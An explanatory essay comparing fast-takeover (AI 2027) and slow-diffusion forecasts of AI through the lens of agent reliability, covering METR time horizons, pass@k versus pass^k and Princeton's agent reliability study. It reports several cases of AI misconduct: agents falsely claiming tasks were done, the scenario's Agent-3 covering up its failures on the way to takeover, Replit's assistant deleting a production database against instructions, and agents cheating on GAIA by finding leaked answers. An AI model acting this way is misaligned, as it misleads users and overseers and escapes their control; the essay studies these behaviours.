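# Capability and Reliability in Forecasts of AI Takeover and Slow AI Diffusion

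## What is the difference between a capable AI and a reliable one?

Forecasters disagree by decades about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world, and part of the disagreement concerns two properties that people conflate in everyday speech. *Capability* is what an AI system can do at least some of the time, under favourable conditions. *Reliability* is how dependably it does a task across repeated runs, changed conditions and rare cases, and how bad its failures are. A system can be very capable but unreliable. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that result but also notes that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task, and it calls such a profile "jagged".

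In fast-takeover forecasts, AI automates AI research within a few years, and misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, then gain control. In the best-known scenario, AI 2027, coding agents speed up research in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the slow-diffusion view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, AI's effects spread over decades because applications, trust and institutions change slowly. Reliability separates the two views because AI must work reliably without supervision to do research without people, and nobody has settled whether that reliability arrives soon after capability or much later.

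### Models, agents and tests

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. An AI *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to reach a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, finds no widely accepted definition of an agent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word only for systems that plan and act "with little to no human oversight".

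A model needs other software to take actions such as clicking a button. This software, called the *scaffold*, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back for the next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A poor score may be due to problems with either one.

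A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and the *success rate* is the share of attempts that pass. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has access to a database and a written company policy. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the customer got the necessary information. The database check matters because an agent can tell the customer "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. Scoring rules can also have gaps. Anthropic reports that, on a successor to this benchmark, its model Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result, which the test as written scored as a failure.

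A success rate means little to someone who does not know how hard the tasks were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation non-profit METR, proposed a more intuitive measure. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. To find it, METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks and runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

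METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, although people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The two hours are how long the task would take a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable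 Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

### One agent, two numbers

Suppose an agent succeeds at some task with probability 0.8 on each attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. Let it make five attempts. All five fail with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so the chance of at least one success is 99.97%. Researchers write this as pass@5. The chance that all five succeed, which they write as pass^5, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With more attempts the gap widens further:

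| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 11% |

This agent is nearly perfect for some users and fairly poor for others. Pass@k is the right measure for someone who can pick the best attempt. Programmers often can, because they can run tests on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the convention of counting a problem as solved if any of k sample programs works. Discarding the four bad programs wastes only some computing time.

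But picking the best attempt requires a trustworthy check, and the failed attempts must do no damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly states that the usual estimates of both measures hold only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Testers can reset a simulated airline between runs, but if an agent buys the wrong ticket from a real airline, its next attempt starts with less money in the account.

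Pass^k is useful when every attempt must succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for customer service, where many people make the same request and each gets one answer. If five customers ask the agent above for the same thing, an average of four will get it, and the chance that all five will is about one in three.

Some of the variation between attempts is deliberate, since language models normally choose their words with an element of randomness. Turning the randomness off does not remove all of the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it off wherever the model allowed, and they attribute the remaining differences between runs to causes such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changing server load.

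The assumption of independence is harder to defend. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks. If attempts were independent, all eight attempts at a task would have succeeded about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The measured figure was about 25%, probably because an agent passes some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when attempts share some hidden condition, the true pass^k is at least as high as the simple formula gives, and usually higher. By the same reasoning, the true pass@k is usually lower.

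A second agent could always solve the same four tasks out of five and always fail the other. Its average success rate would also be 80%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%, because repeating a task would never change the result. For most practical purposes, this agent would be better than the one in the table, because its owner could learn which tasks not to give it, which isn't possible with the agent in the table.

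Real agents fall between these two. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it could do about two thirds of them at least once but only about one third every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 26 of the 48 tasks in one group (54%), and on all three attempts on 15 (31%). That leaves 11 tasks that the model could do but did not do consistently.

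Some researchers define reliability only as repeated success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, measures capability by the average success rate and reliability by success on every run. This is easy to measure, but it leaves out much of what people mean when they call a colleague reliable. Rabanser and colleagues, who draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, and consistency between runs is only one of the four. Another is robustness, such as whether an agent handles "end my plan" as well as it handles "cancel my subscription". Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results. They use "safety" to mean limited harm when something goes wrong, which needs its own measure because a success rate doesn't distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file.

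### Who checks the work

How much reliability matters depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as in *augmentation*, or nobody does, as in *automation*. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They think human review helps explain how coding assistants spread so widely despite making mistakes.

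An agent that handles a thousand refund requests and gets 90% of them right makes a hundred errors. If an employee reads each proposed refund before any money moves, the errors take up some of the employee's time. If the refunds go out without review, the same error rate means that a hundred customers receive the wrong amount.

Review takes time and misses some errors. An employee who catches nine errors in ten still lets ten of the hundred bad refunds through, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of over-reliance, in which users accept wrong outputs because they sound fluent and confident. If checking an answer takes as long as producing one, an assistant saves no time. It would help a great deal if the errors were predictable. If all hundred mistakes were on refunds in foreign currencies, the company could have a person handle those and automate everything else.

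A success rate alone can mislead someone deciding whether to do without a reviewer, because it doesn't show what kinds of failure occur. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points on which writers from both sides agree. One is that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably carry out the request "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. The essay compares such a system with a human travel agent, who might book a flight that leaves too early in the morning because the customer never mentioned a preference, but would not book one to London by accident. An AI agent might get lost in the website's menus for no apparent reason, fail to book anything, and then report that it had completed the task.

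The human and the AI can both disappoint customers, and they might even satisfy the same number. But the human's mistakes stay close to what the customer wanted, and the customer finds them on reading the ticket. The AI's false report is worse than the missing booking because it removes the customer's reason to check, and the customer may discover the problem only at the airport. Asterisk's contributors made the general point that an AI system can do a kind of task well on average and still, at its worst, behave far worse than any human would. They expected AI to be useful where a person can reasonably verify the work, and thought it possible that even in 2029 it would remain unfit for settings that demand high assurance.

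The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thought a fix for such flaws was plausible within five years and probable within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to take much longer. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

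## What do the fast-takeover and slow-diffusion camps say about reliability?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the fast-takeover scenario published in April 2025, begins in mid-2025 with agents that often bungle ordinary errands and that few people use. By early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, that speeds up its research on algorithms by 50%. But Agent-1 is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before, and the scenario compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

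About a year later, in March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder called Agent-3. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The copies have taken over the coding, and the human engineers stay on to manage them, partly because AI is still weak at judging which research is worth doing.

Much of this improvement comes from a training method. OpenBrain lets a model spend far more computation than usual on a problem, keeps the best answers, and trains the next model to produce answers of that quality directly. This already worked for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, the models of early 2027 are also good at judging work that has no single right answer, so the method improves them at many other tasks. If AI judges stayed unreliable on such work, the method would not extend to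 those tasks.

Agent-3 is less dependable when it reports on its own work. It sometimes covers up evidence of failure, and people need several days to double-check what it does in one day, so OpenBrain has the older Agent-2 help supervise it. The takeover later in the story depends both on AI that works well without help and on people being unable to check its work fast enough.

### Where the 80% comes from

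*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the scenario's supplement on dates, defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing tasks on average 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Coding tasks include programming an experiment but not choosing which experiment to run.

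This definition doesn't include a success rate, but Lifland and Jurkovic require 80% success when they translate it into a METR time horizon. They reason that if AI skills were as even as human skills, a little under 50% would be enough. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it, and Lifland and Jurkovic require the AI to be at least as fast and cheap as those people, so even an equally good human team would fail this condition about half the time. But current AI skills are very uneven. Lifland guesses that an agent with a 40% success rate would reach only 45–50% if it had ten times as long, so the threshold for current systems might have to be above 90%. He expects a superhuman coder to plan well and correct its own mistakes, so he lowers the threshold to 80%, a level at which METR also publishes figures. He calls this number highly uncertain.

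The forecast assumes that a system which finishes 80% of tasks within human time and cost could finish many of the others with more effort, not that an AI company would tolerate one ruined project in five. This assumption is reasonable if the system detects its own failures. Extra time doesn't fix failures like the false report of a booked flight.

Forecasters disagree about how long the tasks must be. Lifland's central estimate for real work is six months, with an 80% chance that the right figure lies between one week and 12 years. He raises the estimate to ten years for METR's test tasks because real work gives poorer feedback and because the people who set METR's times, though competent, were not the world's best and often didn't know the project. This twentyfold increase is the method's allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work. It delays the superhuman coder by about 19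 months if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, the forecast's central estimate. Jurkovic required only a month and a half on the same tests, since METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the group defends METR's straight line as a good place for a forecast to start. But *Timelines Forecast* leaves the straight line quite quickly, and this matters a great deal for reliability. The best public model in March 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Getting from there to ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 16 doublings, or six years at a steady pace. Lifland also gave a 45% chance to a faster pattern, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The times then form a shrinking series:

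4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Under this pattern the horizon passes every finite length within 45 months, and it passes ten years after about 37. Suppose a critic argues that real work is far messier than METR's tests and raises the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range. At a steady pace this adds two and a half years. Under the faster pattern it adds about four months. Someone who accepts the faster pattern can therefore grant nearly everything that the critics say about reliability and still expect a superhuman coder soon. (The full model also counts AI's own help with research, which brings the dates closer still.)

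Lifland puts more weight on a second method, which lists the gaps one by one. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and adds time for each way in which the real job is harder. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The figures are median months of progress at the pace of 2024:

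| What the AI must also handle | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of about a month, at 80% success | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| An AI company's specialised work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The success rate stays at 80% from the first row on, and none of the named gaps concerns how bad the failures are. The third row is the closest to the dispute over reliability, and its two estimates differ by a factor of three. Lifland's range for it runs from less than a month to almost four years. He writes that progress on easily scored tasks has repeatedly surprised him, while the real-world effects have been smaller than he expected. The FutureSearch forecasters point out that an agent without a score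 to optimize has to work out what dozens of colleagues want, which keeps changing.

Taking all factors into account, Jurkovic's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* presents FutureSearch's argument and adds the problem of dividing one project among a team of agents and combining the results. *Comments on AI 2027* objects more generally that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply grants that chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. The objection seems to me a good reason to widen the range in the last row of the table, though it doesn't show by how much.

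### Later versions of the forecast

In May 2025 Lifland moved his model's medians 15 to 18 months later, mostly because he had underestimated how much harder research gets as it advances. He did not change the 80% reliability threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, moved the median another three to five years later and introduced a new main milestone, the *automated coder*, which is an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The largest part of the delay came from expecting AI to help less before that milestone. About seven months came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the group had predicted.

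Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, admitted in the same post that he didn't know how to interpret the horizons. He wasn't sure whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but nobody had measured that regularly enough.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median requirement for an automated coder was an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland's was 125 years. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland thought the difference arose partly because Kokotajlo accepted a lower success rate and partly because he expected the necessary tasks to be shorter. Kokotajlo also argued that an AI needs only to improve faster than its tasks get longer, which Lifland said he didn't fully understand. Yet when Lifland put his own requirement into Kokotajlo's version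 of the model, the automated coder arrived only 14 months later, in December 2029 instead of October 2028. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the delay would have been about 31 months. AXRP's *50* (2026), an August podcast interview with Lifland, took up the related question of when time horizons go infinite.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from outside the group, is also fairly bullish. Its author raised his expectations after several new models beat his predictions on easy-to-check software tasks. But he expects the 90% success horizon to be tasks that take people hours or days, even where AI can sometimes finish work that takes them months.

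### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long wait

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027*, distinguishes three things that progress at different speeds. *Methods* are techniques such as large language models, *applications* are the products companies build with them, and *adoption* is people's decision to use those products. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, but those people still have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

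Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. The two had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think a major reason is that testers can't foresee every situation a complex model will encounter. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been flagging cases that doctors had already spotted.

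Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how a system becomes reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because developers could expand real-world driving only as far as was safe at each stage. They call this the "capability-reliability gap", and they see it in agents too. A wrongly booked trip is far less serious than a car crash, but it is expensive enough that a company can't let an agent learn by booking thousands of them. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so some of this learning may have to happen separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

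If the slow-diffusion camp is right, a better model still has to go through the slow rounds of real use. Its members also expect unreliability to work against a takeover. They argue that businesses will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, and that regulation can add pressure where profit isn't enough. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs to having a person approve every action, which would waste most of the benefit or lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

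The argument is strongest for hospitals and roads and weaker for AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time and a company can run many experiments at once.

### Do people wait for reliable AI?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but doctors simply opened ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, even though some lawyers had embarrassed themselves by citing nonexistent cases. When an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler",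 its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

The group cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces as users of AI. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and already use their latest models in their own research, which they can do without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI.

In its reply, the group also disputes that learning from real use must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so the group blames the long development of self-driving cars on how much data current AI needs, and expects future AI to need less. The comparison somewhat understates how much learning driving takes, since teenagers have already spent about sixteen years learning about objects, roads and other people. But it does show that developing a self-driving car doesn't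 have to take two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They declined to respond point by point because they thought the two sides' assumptions differed so much that they would talk past each other. Their main objection was that people can have access to a tool without using it much. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

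The 76% and the 12% come from different surveys and don't directly contradict each other. In both cases, a doctor still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even unreliable AI is good for catching errors, and a doctor who ignores a bad suggestion loses only a little time. So the uptake figures are good evidence that people accept mistakes when they can catch them. They are much weaker evidence on whether a hospital would let AI treat patients without review, the step that the slow-diffusion camp expects to take a long time.

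### What the two sides wrote together

The joint essay in Asterisk came from a July 2025 workshop where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also shared doubts about AI in high-assurance settings in 2029, mainly because a system must deal with many kinds of rare error. Both camps accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much bigger than the other camp does, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

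The essay defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and this includes being as reliable. Both sides agree that AI will spread gradually before strong AGI, as industries become convinced that it is reliable enough. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would make the world anything but normal. They disagree about how anyone could build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can build it in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to automate AI research first and then solve the remaining problems. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, that of his co-author Thomas Larsen was 2033, and Lifland's was 2035. These dates roughly fit the five to ten years the group allowed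 for fixing everyday flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor expected those flaws to last much longer.

The group expects AI to code reliably before it can run everyday errands reliably. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was late 2029. Yet both had signed an essay saying they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't book flights reliably at the end of 2029. These positions are compatible because an AI company can test code before using it and discard what doesn't work, whereas a traveller may discover that a ticket is to the wrong city only after paying for it. The fast forecast therefore requires dependable work in AI research some years before it requires dependable work everywhere else, so evidence from hospitals and travel websites bears on it only indirectly.

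Narayanan and Kapoor don't think automating AI research would be enough, because an AI that improves its own design still can't remove external obstacles such as regulation and the need for real-world trials. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

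## How is the reliability of AI agents measured, and is it keeping up with accuracy?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion depends partly on a gap between capability and reliability. In February 2026, they and four colleagues at Princeton released a study that tries to measure this gap. People who expect such a gap could easily choose metrics that show one. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, their essay about the study, that to guard against this, they settled the list of metrics before running any experiments.

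The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks. In the airline half of τ-bench, the agent handles customers' requests under a written policy. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as answer keys that required the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbade it. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each has one short correct answer, and people typically get more than 90% of such questions right.

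### Four dimensions and how to test them

**Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The researchers ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the outcome consistency of that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, because its result is perfectly repeatable. The researchers wanted a measure separate from accuracy, and this one distinguishes the two imaginary agents from the first section, which both succeed 80% of the time. The agent that always solves the same four tasks in five scores 1, while the agent with an 80% chance on every task averages about 0.49 over five runs.

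Three more metrics measure whether, across runs, the agent takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. Agents usually choose the same kinds of action but vary the order. The variation can matter even when every run succeeds. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards, the problems caused by an interruption halfway through will depend on which it did first.

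**Robustness** is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. For one test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In another, the researchers changed the format of the agent's tools, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of hitting a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

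The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. According to the procedure in Rabanser and colleagues' appendix, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls fail for good (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration* compares these ratings with results, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and random ratings would score 0.5. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always gives a rating of 70 is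 perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. The third metric, the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, so poor calibration and poor discrimination both lower it.

The study defines safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks a rule during a task and how serious the violations are. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for problems such as an excessive refund or a skipped identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation, and the harm score is higher when violations are minor. The researchers calculate risk by multiplying the amounts by which the two scores fall short of 1. An agent with 97% compliance and a harm score of 0.5 has a risk of 0.03 × 0.5, or 0.015. Its safety score is about 0.985, which is close to perfect even though the agent breaks a rule in about one task out of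 33.

The harm score is easy to misread because it covers only the tasks in which an agent broke a rule. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune column *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, called Gemini 3 Pro terrible at avoiding potentially catastrophic mistakes, citing its score of just 25%. But Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page of τ-bench results from March 2026, lists an agent with the same score that broke a rule in about 3% of tasks.

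Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

### What improved and what didn't

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares the averages of the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents:

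| Metric | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Compliance | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Calibration differs most between the groups, and the accurate agents also break far fewer rules. Discrimination hardly differs, and even the most accurate agent scores 0.54 on it, barely better than guessing. That agent's stated confidence would be almost no help to a company deciding which cases to leave to it and which to pass to an employee.

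Across models released over 24 months, calibration and compliance improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

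Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. On τ-bench, the agent has a short list of tools and few valid ways to use them, so a small misunderstanding does limited damage. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search and take a very different course from there.

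### Errors in the first version

Four readers independently noticed that the preprint's formula for outcome consistency was wrong. The formula compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible at that success rate, but it used an estimate of variation that is too big by a factor of 5/4 when there are five runs. Any disagreement between runs therefore produced a score below zero, which the software raised to zero. So an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. In effect, the metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

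That share is useful to know, but it is a much harsher measure than the intended scale. On τ-bench, the old scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. Some of the models differ, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the correction can only raise an agent's score for a given set of results. The 30% to 75% range in the researchers' essay comes from the old formula.

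The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a directory the agent could open, and some folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosts a copy of GAIA and looked up the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems before the final runs. They also fixed faults that had lowered agents' scores, including missing software that had made them fail every question with an Excel spreadsheet. The old GAIA figures could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how often each agent cheated and how many questions with spreadsheets it was given.

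### Did reliability improve at one-seventh the rate of accuracy?

This claim has spread widely, and Kahn's column is an early source for it. He wrote that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on customer service, but he seems to have swapped the two figures. The software company causaLens' article about the preprint, *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, reports that on GAIA, the general benchmark, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, about one-seventh as fast. This fits the published paper, in which GAIA is the benchmark with barely any improvement.

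The one-seventh figure therefore describes one benchmark, in an earlier version of the study that had a faulty formula and leaked answers. The text of the published paper repeats the general finding but gives no ratio, and it would be a mistake to quote the old one as a current result.

A ratio like this would be hard to interpret even with clean data. Accuracy starts at 17% in the tracker and has a long way to rise, whereas reliability starts at 0.69 and cannot go above 1. If we instead compare how much of the shortfall disappears between the lowest score and the highest, failures drop from 83.3% to 20.0%, a reduction of 76%, and the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a reduction of 58%. Reliability still lags on this comparison, though by far less than a factor of seven. (The comparison has its own weakness, since a reliability score of 0.87 doesn't mean that anything happens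 87% of the time.)

In their essay, the researchers also acknowledge, against their own argument, that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two models with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can fail in very different ways, and only one of them may be fit to use. A critic could object that a model that never fails is automatically consistent and can safely report complete confidence. In Appendix B of the paper, Rabanser and colleagues grant that this is correct at 100% accuracy but call it irrelevant in practice, since current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep building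 harder ones.

The formula for consistency shows how accurate an agent must be before the critic is right. If an agent's accuracy is a, its average consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, roughly the best in the tracker, the minimum is only 0.36, so the agent could be very consistent or quite erratic. At 95% the minimum is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. The researchers' reply is therefore sound for today's scores on these benchmarks but gets weaker as accuracy approaches 100%. They partly concede this in their essay, where they ask whether people might tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably on 1% of tasks. For high-stakes work without supervision, they say accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. Even then, the severity of the remaining failures would matter.

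The tracker's overall score supports the researchers' case less well than their separate metrics do. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, and across all 15 agents the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the two are nearly the same thing. A largely favourable reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, raised a similar worry, asking whether the twelve metrics were correlated with one another and criticising the decision to weight them equally.

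Part of the correlation comes from how the score is built. The published figures match a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. If an agent always claims to be certain, the gap between its confidence and the result is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its Brier score equals its accuracy. Most agents on τ-bench come close to this because they are severely overconfident. In the March results, one agent with 80.8% accuracy had a predictability of 0.81, and another with 50.0% had 0.51. The researchers wanted metrics that would not rise automatically with accuracy, but on this benchmark predictability, which makes up a third of the overall score, largely does.

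The same applies to some of the improvement in calibration. An agent that always reports full confidence becomes better calibrated just by failing less often. Some of the improvement is real, though, since newer Claude models report more moderate confidence on τ-bench. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 is the only model whose reported confidence is consistently below its accuracy.

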